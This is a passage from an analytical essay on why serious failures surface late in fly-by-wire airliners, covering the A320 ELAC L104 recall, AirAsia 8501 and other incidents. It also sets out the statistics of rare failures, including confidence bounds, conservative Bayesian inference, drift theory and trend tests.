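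The alert came on four times during the flight. After the fourth, a member of the crew appears to have reset the circuit breaker, as the engineer had done. The breaker supplied one of the computers that control the rudder, and resetting it in the air disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and put the flight controls into alternate law. The rudder moved 2 degrees to the left, and the aircraft rolled to 54 degrees. According to Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash*, nine seconds passed before either pilot moved a stick.

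The copilot then pulled back and the aircraft climbed steeply. The captain gave the ambiguous order "pull down". AVweb's *Air Asia Report* says that the copilot took this as an instruction to pull, and that the two pilots then moved their sticks in conflicting directions without the captain clearly taking over. The aircraft entered a prolonged stall "beyond the capability of the flight crew to recover", a phrase quoted in AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015).

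The airspeed displays were working this time, so missing speeds cannot explain the stall. The accident is useful evidence about flight 447 because it suggests that an abrupt change to alternate law at cruising altitude, with a roll to correct and two independent sticks, can be enough to lead to a stall even when the instruments are right.

### The JetBlue upset and the grounding of November 2025

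On 30 October 2025, 37 years after the A320 entered service, the nose of JetBlue flight 1230 dropped as it cruised at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico in smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft, built in 2005, lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people aboard suffered minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced on an unofficial site, NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the dive. The crew diverted to Tampa.

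In a preliminary assessment, Airbus identified a malfunction of an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of a pair that control pitch and roll on the A320, as a possible contributing factor. On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The same day, regulators in Europe and North America ordered airlines to replace or modify every affected computer before the aircraft's next flight with passengers.

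The JetBlue aircraft lost only 100 feet, but the order addressed a more serious risk. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the same malfunction could move the elevators far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

About 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation were potentially affected, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). Industry sources told The National (2025) that airlines could fix about two-thirds of the affected aircraft by going back to an earlier version of the software, while hundreds might need new hardware. Airbus estimated about three hours of work per aircraft, and Wizz Air said it had updated all its affected A320-family aircraft overnight. In the United States, the order covered 2,007 aircraft, but the FAA estimated that only about 550 had a configuration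 that might need work.

### Old hardware or new software

AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that the weakness described in Airbus's alert affected one model of the computer, ELAC B, running version L104 of the software. ELAC B with earlier software and the newer ELAC E were not affected.

If Airbus is right, the problem appeared because the software changed. The same hardware had been acceptable with version L103+, and airlines made it acceptable again by reinstalling that version. The hardware may have contributed, since a particle has to disturb something physical, and the newer computer was exempt. But that exemption could be due to tougher circuits or to different software. On the evidence so far, a recent program exposed a weakness in how an existing computer handled corrupted data.

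Radiation can cause this kind of error when a fast particle strikes a memory chip and turns a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. This is a known hazard at cruising altitude, and designers are supposed to protect against it. In an engineers' mailing-list discussion, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, one contributor listed standard protections, such as keeping three copies of each critical value, and guessed that the developers of L104 had added a function without protecting its data. The SCSC Newsletter (2026), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, made a similar guess and added that the other computing channels might not have cross-checked the new function. If either guess is right, particles had been striking the hardware all along, and earlier software had kept the strikes from causing failures.

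Ladkin (2025), a safety engineer, was less sure in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* that software fully explained the problem. He noticed that the European directive required operators to "replace or modify" each computer and did not mention reinstalling software, so he suggested that computers carrying L104 might have had different, more vulnerable circuits. He also thought L104 might respond to certain combinations of data that the older program ignored. The circuit explanation looks less likely, because airlines could fix many aircraft by loading the old program into the same computers.

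The role of radiation remains unproven. The NTSB's text, reposted as *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), lists the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor", based on Airbus's preliminary assessment. It does not mention the sun. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a short notice based on early data from the United States, says that the nose-down movement lasted four to five seconds and likely happened as control switched from one ELAC to the other.

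Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus are relying on that notice. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that their complaint alleges JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers. They have not yet proved this. The two explanations are compatible, because corrupted data in one computer could have made the other take over. The SCSC Newsletter reported in May 2026 that the NTSB investigation was still open and that Airbus had released nothing further.

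Airbus had introduced L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. Every such improvement to an old aircraft adds code that has little service experience. The ELAC has gone through many versions. A rule published by the US Department of Transportation cites directives from 2003 and 2005 that replaced standard L80 with L81 and required L83 or L91 on some A321s, and the rule itself requires still newer standards.

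### Three reasons for lateness

A failure can appear late because an original flaw needs a rare trigger, because someone has changed a part or the software, or because people have begun to use the aircraft differently. The six cases below are grouped by these causes.

| Flight | Type and years since it entered service | Main reason for lateness | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 124 | 777, 10 years | Program changed in service | A later software version apparently exposed an original error, and two accelerometers had failed |
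| Qantas 72 | A330, 14 years | Rare trigger for an original flaw | Two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart |
| XL Airways 888T | A320, 20 years | Changed way of operating | Unprotected rinsing, then an improvised low-speed test |
| Lufthansa 1829 | A321, 20 years | Rare trigger for an original flaw | Two sensors frozen at nearly the same angle during a climb |
| AirAsia 8501 | A320, 26 years | Changed way of operating | An in-flight reset to clear a recurring fault |
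| JetBlue 1230 | A320, 37 years | Program changed in service | Software version L104, on Airbus's preliminary assessment |

Some of these entries are debatable. Malaysia Airlines 124 could also count as an original flaw, since the software had contained the error from the beginning. XL Airways 888T and AirAsia 8501 involved departures from normal practice on those particular flights, and there is no evidence that airlines in general had begun to operate A320s that way. AirAsia's cracked joint was also a worn part. The summary *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* lists a design fault by the manufacturer as a contributor to the Lufthansa incident, which supports the incident's place in the table, but the interim report does not establish that the flaw dated from the A321's introduction.

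More years of experience with an unchanged design gradually reveal its rare triggers, but they reveal much less about a program that airlines loaded last month. JetBlue 1230 came 37 years after the A320's introduction, but measured from the release of L104 it was an early failure, of the same general kind as those of the A320's first years. The SCSC Newsletter article called it surprising that the upset came so soon after the update.

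None of the six repeats flight 447's exact sequence, but parts of it recur. Twice, faulty sensors agreed with each other and outvoted a working one. The Qantas 72 accident, like flight 447's, depended on a rule that worked well for the faults its designers had in mind. At Perpignan and over the Java Sea, as over the Atlantic, pilots had to fly without the protections and stalled the aircraft.

### What a list of late failures leaves out

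These six cases cannot show whether fly-by-wire aircraft fail more often late in life than early, because they were chosen for having come late. A list of early failures, including the A320's four accidents between 1988 and 1993, would look just as persuasive. Investigators also write long reports mainly about events that hurt people or nearly did, so both lists leave out harmless versions of the same faults.

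Late failures would be plentiful even if the risk per flight never changed, because a successful type makes most of its flights when it is old. Suppose that a fleet grows steadily, so that the number of flights each year is proportional to the type's age. The share of all flights up to year T that took place in the first t years is then

(t/T)²

After 30 years, the first five years account for 1/36 of the flights, or less than 3%. If the risk per flight were constant, more than 97% of the failures would occur after year five.

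By contrast, the A320 family's rate of fatal hull losses appears to have fallen after its early years. Boeing's figures of ten fatal hull losses and 0.24 per million departures imply about 42 million departures by the end of 2008. If departures grew steadily, about 3 million of them took place in the first five and a half years. If Boeing's ten losses include all four early crashes, the rate was about 1.4 per million in that period and about 0.15 afterwards, roughly nine times lower. The growth assumption is crude, but it would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result.

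## What a long safe record shows about rare failures

A serious failure can first appear decades after an airliner enters service even if the risk per flight has never changed. Constant risk is the simplest case, though the A320's accident rate seems to have fallen after its early years. Even in this simple case, we can learn little from a safe record alone.

### A constant risk and a late first failure

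Suppose that a failure has the same small chance p of happening on each exposure, such as a flight or an hour in the air, and that the exposures are independent. The chance of getting through one exposure safely is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The expected wait W until the first failure follows from a short argument. The wait always includes at least one exposure. With probability 1 − p nothing goes wrong on it, and the wait starts again from the beginning, so

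W = 1 + (1 − p)W

which gives W = 1/p. A one-in-a-million failure takes a million exposures on average.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of a critical system that fails once in a billion hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft with this system has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, which implies roughly 100 million flight hours, or 3.3 million a year. If the same fleet also had a hidden flaw that caused a failure once in 50 million hours on average, the expected wait for that failure would be 15 years.

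| Years in service | Chance that the flaw has not yet caused a failure |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 21 | 25% |
| 30 | 14% |

One in four such fleets would operate for 21 years, the length of fly-by-wire Airbus service in 2009, without the failure occurring. The flaw would be just as dangerous as before, and the expected wait from then on would still be 15 years. After 21 years, a design with ten independent flaws of this kind would have, on average, two or three left undiscovered.

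### What a clean record rules out

A clean record does rule out high risks, because a high risk would probably have produced a failure by now. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a record of n safe exposures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true risk were above the 95% upper bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

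Neither the A330 nor the A340 had had a fatal accident in airline service before flight 447. The Qantas 72 investigation report gives the two types' combined flying time as over 28 million hours, a figure from 2011 that is probably too high for May 2009. Even with that many hours, the upper bound on the fatal accident rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 9 million hours. The usual requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners is 10⁻⁹ per hour, about a hundred times lower. The comparison is loose, because fatal accidents also have causes outside the aircraft's systems. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁹ would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 900 years for the fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

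Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an observer's beliefs about the failure rate and updates them with the record. For an observer who starts with no opinion, the chance of getting through a further t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The observer should therefore expect only an even chance that another period as long as the last one will be safe. In a growing fleet, that second period takes less calendar time. The even-chance calculation agrees with the upper bound, since it also gives a 5% probability that the failure rate is above 3/t₀.

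### Counting triggers instead of flights

The risk of losing an aircraft after its airspeed readings fail is r × q, where r is the chance that the readings fail on a given flight and q is the chance that the crew then lose the aircraft. Only flights on which the readings failed provide direct evidence about q, and on most flights before June 2009 the readings did not fail.

The thirteen earlier events that the BEA studied all ended safely. If they were independent, the 95% upper bound on q is

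1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

So even thirteen safe outcomes could not rule out a one-in-five chance of losing the next aircraft. A best guess would be lower. Littlewood and Strigini used a standard rule for the chance of another success after n successes in n trials, again for an observer with no prior opinion:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For thirteen events this is 14/15, which leaves about a 7% chance of loss in the next one.

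Counting triggers doesn't make the record weaker. If the thirteen events came from N flights, r is about 13/N and the bound on q is roughly 3/13, so their product is about 3/N, the same bound as for N safe flights. But splitting the risk into r and q shows when that bound stops applying. If an airline fits a probe that ices up more easily, or flies more often through tropical storms, r rises and the bound from the earlier flights no longer applies. The 21% bound on q still holds as long as the new events are no harder to handle.

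The upper bound can rise or fall depending on which events are counted. The thirteen leave out the TAM event of 2003, and other crews may have had brief, mild failures without reporting them. Adding thirty unreported events that ended safely would lower the bound to about 7%, but it would then apply to a milder average event. If investigators had picked events because they ended safely, the bound would be meaningless, but that does not seem to have happened, since no A330 or A340 had been lost this way before. However, the count stops just before the accident that prompted it. Including flight 447 makes the record one loss in fourteen and raises the upper bound to about 30%. That figure may be too high, because the BEA would not have compiled the list without the crash.

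Dependence between the events mostly weakens the evidence. Crews from the same airline share training and habits, so thirteen good outcomes among similar crews are weaker evidence about other crews. If the thirteen events carried only as much information as six independent ones, the bound would rise to 39%.

### Common flaws come out first

A complex aircraft has many hidden flaws, and they cause failures at very different rates. A flaw that causes λ failures per hour has a chance e^(−λt) of remaining hidden for t hours. If engineers fix every flaw for good the first time it causes a failure, the flaw's expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

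λe^(−λt)

The table shows four flaws after a million hours of use.

| Average time between failures caused by the flaw | Chance that it is still hidden | Expected contribution, per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 failures |
| 1 million hours | 37% | 368 failures |
| 10 million hours | 90% | 90 failures |
| 100 million hours | 99% | 10 failures |

Engineers have almost certainly found the most frequent flaw, and the rarest one seldom matters. The greatest remaining danger comes from flaws whose average time between failures is close to the amount of use so far. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, showed that no flaw can contribute more than 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. With N flaws at the start, the expected failure rate after t hours is therefore at most

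N / (et)

For 100 flaws and 100 million hours of operation, the limit is 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, still several hundred times the 10⁻⁹ requirement. This is a worst case, but Bishop and Bloomfield expected it to overstate the failure rate of most realistic systems by less than a factor of ten.

The limit also holds only if engineers fix flaws promptly and people keep using the system in the same way. If engineers need to see d failures before they can diagnose a flaw, the limit becomes d times higher. When people start using a system in a new way, the count of hours for that use starts at zero. Bishop and Bloomfield found signs of this in a Brazilian telephone exchange system, which sometimes failed more often after long use, apparently because engineers were installing it at new sites with different settings and traffic.

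Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, total running time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, from 6,380 units to 74,364. The expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 units to 1,054.

The best-known evidence from the field is Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM software. Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that it is one of the few such studies with usage data, because IBM charged by machine use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fenton and Neil (1999) summarise the result in *Software metrics* by saying that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures that users experienced.

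A fault that causes a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running time would almost never affect a particular customer, but 5,000 customers running the program continuously would encounter it about once a year between them. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years on a single machine, nearly always from a different fault. Adams also found that fixing faults discovered this late brings most users little benefit, and each fix can introduce a new fault, as Airbus's L104 update for the A320 may have done.

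### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A record of known failures can also provide an estimate of the unknown ones. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing. If a log contains n events and f₁ kinds of event have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a kind never seen before is about

f₁ / n

This follows from the same arithmetic as before. A flaw with failure rate λ has probability λte^(−λt) of causing exactly one failure in t hours. That is t times λe^(−λt), the flaw's expected contribution to the combined rate of unseen kinds of failure. Across all flaws, the number of kinds seen exactly once, f₁, divided by t therefore estimates that combined rate. Dividing by the overall rate of events, n/t, gives f₁/n.

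Suppose an airline has logged 50 anomalies in a million flight hours. Five kinds account for 20, 12, 7, 4 and 2 of them, and five other kinds occurred once each. The estimated chance that the next anomaly will be of a new kind is 5/50, or 10%. The airline should expect new kinds at a combined rate of about five per million hours, or one every 200,000 hours.

The Good-Turing estimate works only if known kinds of event can keep recurring. If engineers remove each flaw after its first failure, each kind of failure appears in the log only once, and every later failure is new. A well-maintained fleet can come close to this. Its failures become rarer, but a larger share of them surprise the people who have to deal with them.

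### Why tests cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Ideally, manufacturers would prove that a system is safe enough before passengers depend on it. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculated how long this would take. It considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours.

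| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test that stops at the first failure gives only a very rough estimate, so a convincing test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also assumed a constant failure rate and noted that a changing rate would require more testing still.

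Extrapolating from earlier repairs does not solve the problem. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, one program's chance of failing on a given input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers can test each part of a redundant system to a modest level and multiply the failure probabilities, but the result is valid only if the parts fail independently. The speed probes on flight 447 did not fail independently. Butler and Finelli made the same point about software. Suppose that separate teams write three versions of a program and each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, at least two will fail together about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ times per hour. If the real rate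 is 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 300 times higher, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and engineers could easily take that result as proof of independence.

Real programs share weaknesses even when they are written separately. Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Experiments like this can show that failures are not independent when joint failures are common, but they cannot confirm independence at the very low failure rates an airliner requires.

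Littlewood and Strigini explained that other kinds of evidence also have limits. A team's good record with earlier products helps only if the new product is similar, and nobody has a reliable measure of similarity between programs. A mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may not fit real conditions. On flight 447 the flight control system reacted as designed, so such a proof would probably not have revealed the problem. Combining kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

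Regulators knew this when they certified the A320. Brian Perry, the head of avionics and electrical systems at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceded that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software, according to *design for validation*, a paper on making systems easier to check. The industry's software standard set no numerical target for software errors, because its writers did not trust the available ways of estimating them. It relied on good development practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later edition of the standard, which still gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data.

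### Replies to the pessimists

The sceptical results are strongest for software that runs continuously and must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that testers would need about 16 days to check a system that acts only once a month, if each trial took a tenth of a second. Flight controls act at least ten times a second, so testers cannot speed up their trials in this way. Ashmore argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He warned that where they can, merely following a standard may cause them to miss chances to reduce risk.

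In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument after two decades and still thought it was right. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but engineers had to trust the simulator and the program that checks the answers. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much reliability engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available.

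Some critics of Littlewood and Strigini thought that assigning any failure probability to design faults invited self-delusion. Others used the impossibility of proving a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ to defend certification without numbers. The two replied that people who disagree about which practices make software safe are already disagreeing about probabilities, so they should state them. A calculation that yields low confidence in a system before it enters service is useful information.

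### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before the record begins. Few engineers can justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the part of the prior that their evidence supports. The calculation then gives the least favourable result among all priors consistent with that part, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

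A simple case shows how this works. Suppose that engineers can justify a probability θ that the chance of failure is at most ε, and that they want to claim it is no higher than some larger value b. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where safe exposures have the most trouble exposing it. After n safe exposures, the engineers' confidence in the claim is at least

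θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

Suppose that, before any loss of airspeed readings, Airbus had been 90% sure that crews would crash in at most one in 1,000 such events.

| Claim about the chance of loss per event | Lowest confidence before any events | After 13 safe events | After 300 safe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10 | 90% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| At most 1 in 100 | 90% | 91% | 99% |
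| At most 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Thirteen safe events support the weakest claim fairly well but give almost no support to the other two. Nearly all the confidence in a low risk would have to come from the prior, and a prior of 90% would have been hard to justify. The safety case assumed that crews would apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and none of the thirteen crews had visibly done so. The safe outcomes were reassuring, but the crews' actions were evidence against the assumption behind the prior.

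Prior evidence helps much more when a flaw may not exist at all. Suppose engineers can justify a 90% probability that a program has no flaw of a certain kind. After n safe exposures, the chance of getting through another n safely is at least 97%, however often the flaw would cause failures if it existed. Without that prior, the earlier calculation gave only an even chance. For this reason, Littlewood and Strigini recommended treating good development practice as evidence that a program may be free of faults, rather than as evidence for a particular failure rate. This approach would not work for q, because no review could show that a human crew will never lose control.

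*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends the approach to tests that may depend on one another, which would matter for thirteen crews with similar training. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) derives the lowest chance that software will handle a set number of future demands, given its record and a partial prior. The priors that produce the worst case in such calculations can be artificial, with all the probability on a few exact values that no engineer would single out. As engineers justify more of the prior, the worst case moves towards the ordinary Bayesian answer.

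## How risk can rise as a system ages

Past safe flights are a good guide to the next one only if the risk stays the same. The risk of an aircraft type can rise or fall as the type ages, and accidents may be too rare to show which is happening.

### Triggers and fallback

Splitting the risk into r, the chance of a trigger, and q, the chance that the response to it fails, works for any system with a human fallback, a person who takes over when the automation stops. For n flights a year, the expected number of accidents is

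n · r · q

Engineers can reduce r while something else raises q. The figures below are invented.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 2 million | 2 million |
| Triggers per million flights | 10 | 5 |
| Chance that the fallback fails | 1% | 3% |
| Reported incidents a year | 20 | 10 |
| Expected accidents a year | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Triggers are half as frequent, but the fallback is three times as likely to fail when one occurs, so the accident risk has risen by half. An airline that watches its incident reports sees only the drop in triggers. It would be unlikely to notice the higher risk from its accident record either, because the chance of three years without an accident is 55% at the earlier rate and still 41% at the later one.

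A smaller imbalance has the same effect if it lasts. If triggers fall by 10% a year, the risk rises whenever the chance of fallback failure grows by more than 11% a year.

The two factors may also be linked, since people who meet fewer failures get less practice at handling them. If halving the number of triggers doubled q, better equipment would bring no benefit. A link that strong is unlikely for icing of the speed probes, because most pilots seldom or never met it and better probes would have taken away very little practice.

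### The bathtub curve

Engineers measure how ageing affects a part by its hazard rate, the chance that a part that has reached a given age will fail in the next interval. At United Airlines, 69.2% of one type of engine on the Boeing 737 lasted 1,000 hours without failing, and 63.9% lasted 1,200. So 5.3% of the original engines failed between those ages. Dividing that by the 69.2% still running at 1,000 hours gives a hazard rate of 7.7% for the next 200 hours.

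The best-known pattern is the bathtub curve. The hazard rate starts high because some parts have manufacturing or installation defects. It then falls to a low, flat level and finally climbs as the parts wear out. Simple parts that rub, burn or bend, such as tyres and brake pads, often wear out this way.

When United Airlines analysed its aircraft components over several years, 89% showed no wear-out. Only 4% followed the full bathtub curve, in which failures are frequent early in a component's life and again as it wears out. Another 2% wore out without the early peak, and 5% became gradually more likely to fail, with no clear age at which wear-out began. For many complex items, scheduled overhauls made failures more frequent because each overhaul brought back the early period of defects.

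Software does not wear out. A program given the same inputs in the same state will do the same thing after twenty years. Its failure rate changes when somebody edits it or when the inputs change. On a graph, the rate would look more like a sawtooth than a bathtub curve, falling as engineers fix flaws and jumping when a new version adds some.

Human skill can recover with practice, unlike a worn brake pad, and an airline's average also changes as pilots retire and join.

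### What changes while the design stays the same

An aircraft type can keep its name and certificate for decades while much about its operation changes. Each change can affect the triggers, the fallback or both.

| Change | Possible effect on triggers | Possible effect on the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced parts | New parts may fail more or less often | Failures may look different from those in training |
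| Updated software | New flaws, as Airbus suspects in version L104 | Messages or modes may differ from those crews learned |
| New routes | More flights may cross tropical storms | Crews may meet failures in unfamiliar conditions |
| Fleet growth | More triggers a year, at the same rate per flight | Fast hiring may leave crews with less experience |
| New generation of operators | Probably little | Fewer people have worked without the automation |
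| Trust built by success | People may skip checks that prevent failures | People may watch less closely and react later |

Trust in automation has affected how trains are driven in Norway. On most lines there, automatic train control (ATC) brakes a train that approaches a red signal too fast. Elvik and Voll (2014), in *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, cite interviews in which a driver admitted sometimes letting the system stop the train for him. Railway staff call this "ATC-behaviour". Drivers on a long route may also pass more than a hundred signals that are nearly always green, so a red one surprises them.

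### Drift toward the boundary

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, thought that commercial pressure tends to push such changes in one direction. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes an organisation's work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails financially if the work crosses the first, its workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and it loses control of the hazard beyond the third. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier methods, and both pressures push the work towards the safety boundary.

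Several layers of defence can hide a system's movement toward the boundary of safe operation. If one defence lapses, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody sees any effect. How close one person is to the boundary also depends on which defences other people have let lapse. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate parts of the business had tried to save money or time in their decisions about stability, cargo, passenger numbers, timetables and docking. None of them could see how these decisions combined. Rasmussen argued that in such a state an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour is enough to cause an accident, and that without that variation, another would have caused one later.

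Part of this account fits flight 447. None of the thirteen earlier crews visibly used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which was one of the defences, and they came to no harm. But there is no evidence that crews used the procedure more often when the A330 was new, so this defence may have been weak from the start rather than weakening over time.

Rasmussen drew on court reports and accident analyses, including those on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. These cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organisations under the same pressure stayed safe. Rasmussen also observed that workers practically never follow instructions exactly, so investigators can find a broken rule after any accident. His own evidence has the same problem, because most businesses have a history of small cost cuts that would look like drift after a disaster.

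Later writers have the same problem. Pruchnicki and Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, describe the theory that risk grows gradually and essentially unrecognised before an accident. If nobody recognises the risk at the time, the evidence for it has to come from hindsight. Reiman and Rollenhagen pointed out that people sometimes explain a major accident in hindsight as fitting an existing safety theory, so even an accident may fail to prove the theory wrong.

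A harsher critique, *Drift into Failure, an obsolete Construct* (2018), calls drift a "mystifying construct". It objects that explanations based on drift treat an accident as a departure from a predefined optimal way of working and disregard engineering design principles. This objection is mainly about how people interpret accidents, so risk could still rise gradually even if the objection is fair.

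For a stronger test of drift, researchers would choose a measure in advance, such as the share of crews who apply a procedure in unannounced simulator checks. They would then track it for years at many airlines, including those that never have an accident.

### Almost totally safe systems

René Amalberti, a French human factors researcher, proposed in *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001) that safety stops improving once the risk of disaster falls to about one in 10 million operations. By then accidents are rare and have little in common, so each one offers few lessons for preventing the next. Managers count incidents instead, but it is unclear how incidents relate to accidents. Amalberti also thought that errors have some value because people learn from them.

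Elvik and Voll examined these ideas using Norwegian railway data from 1962 to 2011. They easily confirmed that a very low risk is difficult to measure. There were only two major train accidents in that period, in 1975 and 2000. Driving a car was about five times as dangerous as taking the train if the comparison period included the 2000 accident, and about 35 times if it did not.

The evidence that safety makes people careless is weaker. Norwegian trains passed red signals nearly 700 times a year between 2006 and 2011, and no collision resulted. Elvik and Voll thought drivers could learn from this that passing a red signal has no serious consequences. With no collisions in about 4,200 events, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about one per 1,400 events. The true safety margin is smaller than this suggests, because many of the signals were red only through a technical fault and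 the track ahead was clear.

In March 2010, a set of empty container wagons rolled away from the Alnabru shunting yard and ran down to Oslo harbour. The rules required staff to set the parking brake on any train parked for more than four hours. Investigators found that nobody at the yard knew the rule and that staff had never followed it. The yard had still operated for nearly forty years without a serious accident, and Elvik and Voll suggest that this record may have made staff overconfident. But compliance cannot have declined if staff never followed the rule, so the rule, like the airspeed procedure, may be a defence that never worked.

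The overall accident figures are also evidence against a general tendency for systems to become less safe as they age. On Elvik and Voll's fitted trend, Norwegian train accidents per kilometre travelled fell by more than 80% in fifty years. Airbus's latest rate for fly-by-wire airliners, one fatal accident in 25 million flights, is well below the supposed limit. In both industries, people have so far learned from failures faster than defences have weakened, at least overall.

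Rasmussen's theory is consistent with this, because he acknowledged that safety campaigns counteract commercial pressure. But the theory fits both rising and falling accident rates, so an airline can't use it to predict which will happen and has to look for a trend in its own data.

### Testing dates for a trend

Tsang (2012), in *A Review on Trend Tests for Failure Data Analysis*, describes several statistical tests for a trend in failure dates. One of the most common is the Laplace test. Suppose that N events happen at times t₁ to t_N during an observation period of length T. If the rate is constant, the events are equally likely to fall anywhere in the period. Their average position, as a fraction of T, should then be close to one-half, with a standard deviation of 1/√(12N). The test measures how far the average is from one-half, in standard deviations:

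U = √(12N) · [(t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N)/(N·T) − ½]

A positive U means events cluster late, which suggests deterioration, and a negative U suggests improvement. If the rate is constant, U falls between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. When observation stops at a failure, analysts leave that failure out of the sum and use its time as T. This matters when investigators compile a list of incidents because of a crash.

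NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute, gives a real series to try this on. Engineers ran a prototype for 1,500 hours and fixed the root cause of every failure. The ten failures came at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. Their average is 568 hours, or 0.379 of the period, so

U = √120 × (0.379 − 0.5) ≈ −1.33

The sign points to improvement, but the result is within the range that chance would produce. Another test that Tsang describes, from a US military handbook, uses the sum

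2 · [ln(T/t₁) + … + ln(T/t_N)]

which gives more weight to very early failures. For the prototype it comes to 37.2, above the 34.2 that marks significance, so this test does find improvement. With so few events the answer can depend on the choice of test, and analysts should make that choice before they see the data.

A series as short as the BEA's thirteen airspeed losses would reveal only a very strong trend. If the rate of triggers per flight doubled steadily over the period, U would average about 0.7. Analysts would need roughly 100 events for an even chance of detecting the change.

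Growth in the fleet can also create a false alarm. If the number of flights a year rises steadily from zero while the risk per flight stays constant, the events will fall, on average, two-thirds of the way through the period. Thirteen such events will give an average U of about 2.1. Analysts can avoid this by measuring t in flights or flying hours instead of years.

Combining data from different operators is also a problem, because aircraft that fly in different conditions may have different failure rates. Tsang advises pooling the test results, not the failure times. The Laplace test can also miss a trend that reverses, because a bathtub pattern, with failures clustered at both ends of the period, can leave the average failure time near the middle and the test statistic U near zero.

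Even a perfect trend test on the dates of airspeed losses would measure only r, the rate of those losses. All thirteen crews recovered, so the dates contain no information about whether q, the chance that a crew fails to recover, was rising. For the invented airline, where incidents halved while risk rose by half, the test would indicate improvement.

### Better reporting or growing danger

A trend in reports can come from a change in how people report events. In this invented example, the number of actual events stays the same for eight years while staff become more willing to report them.

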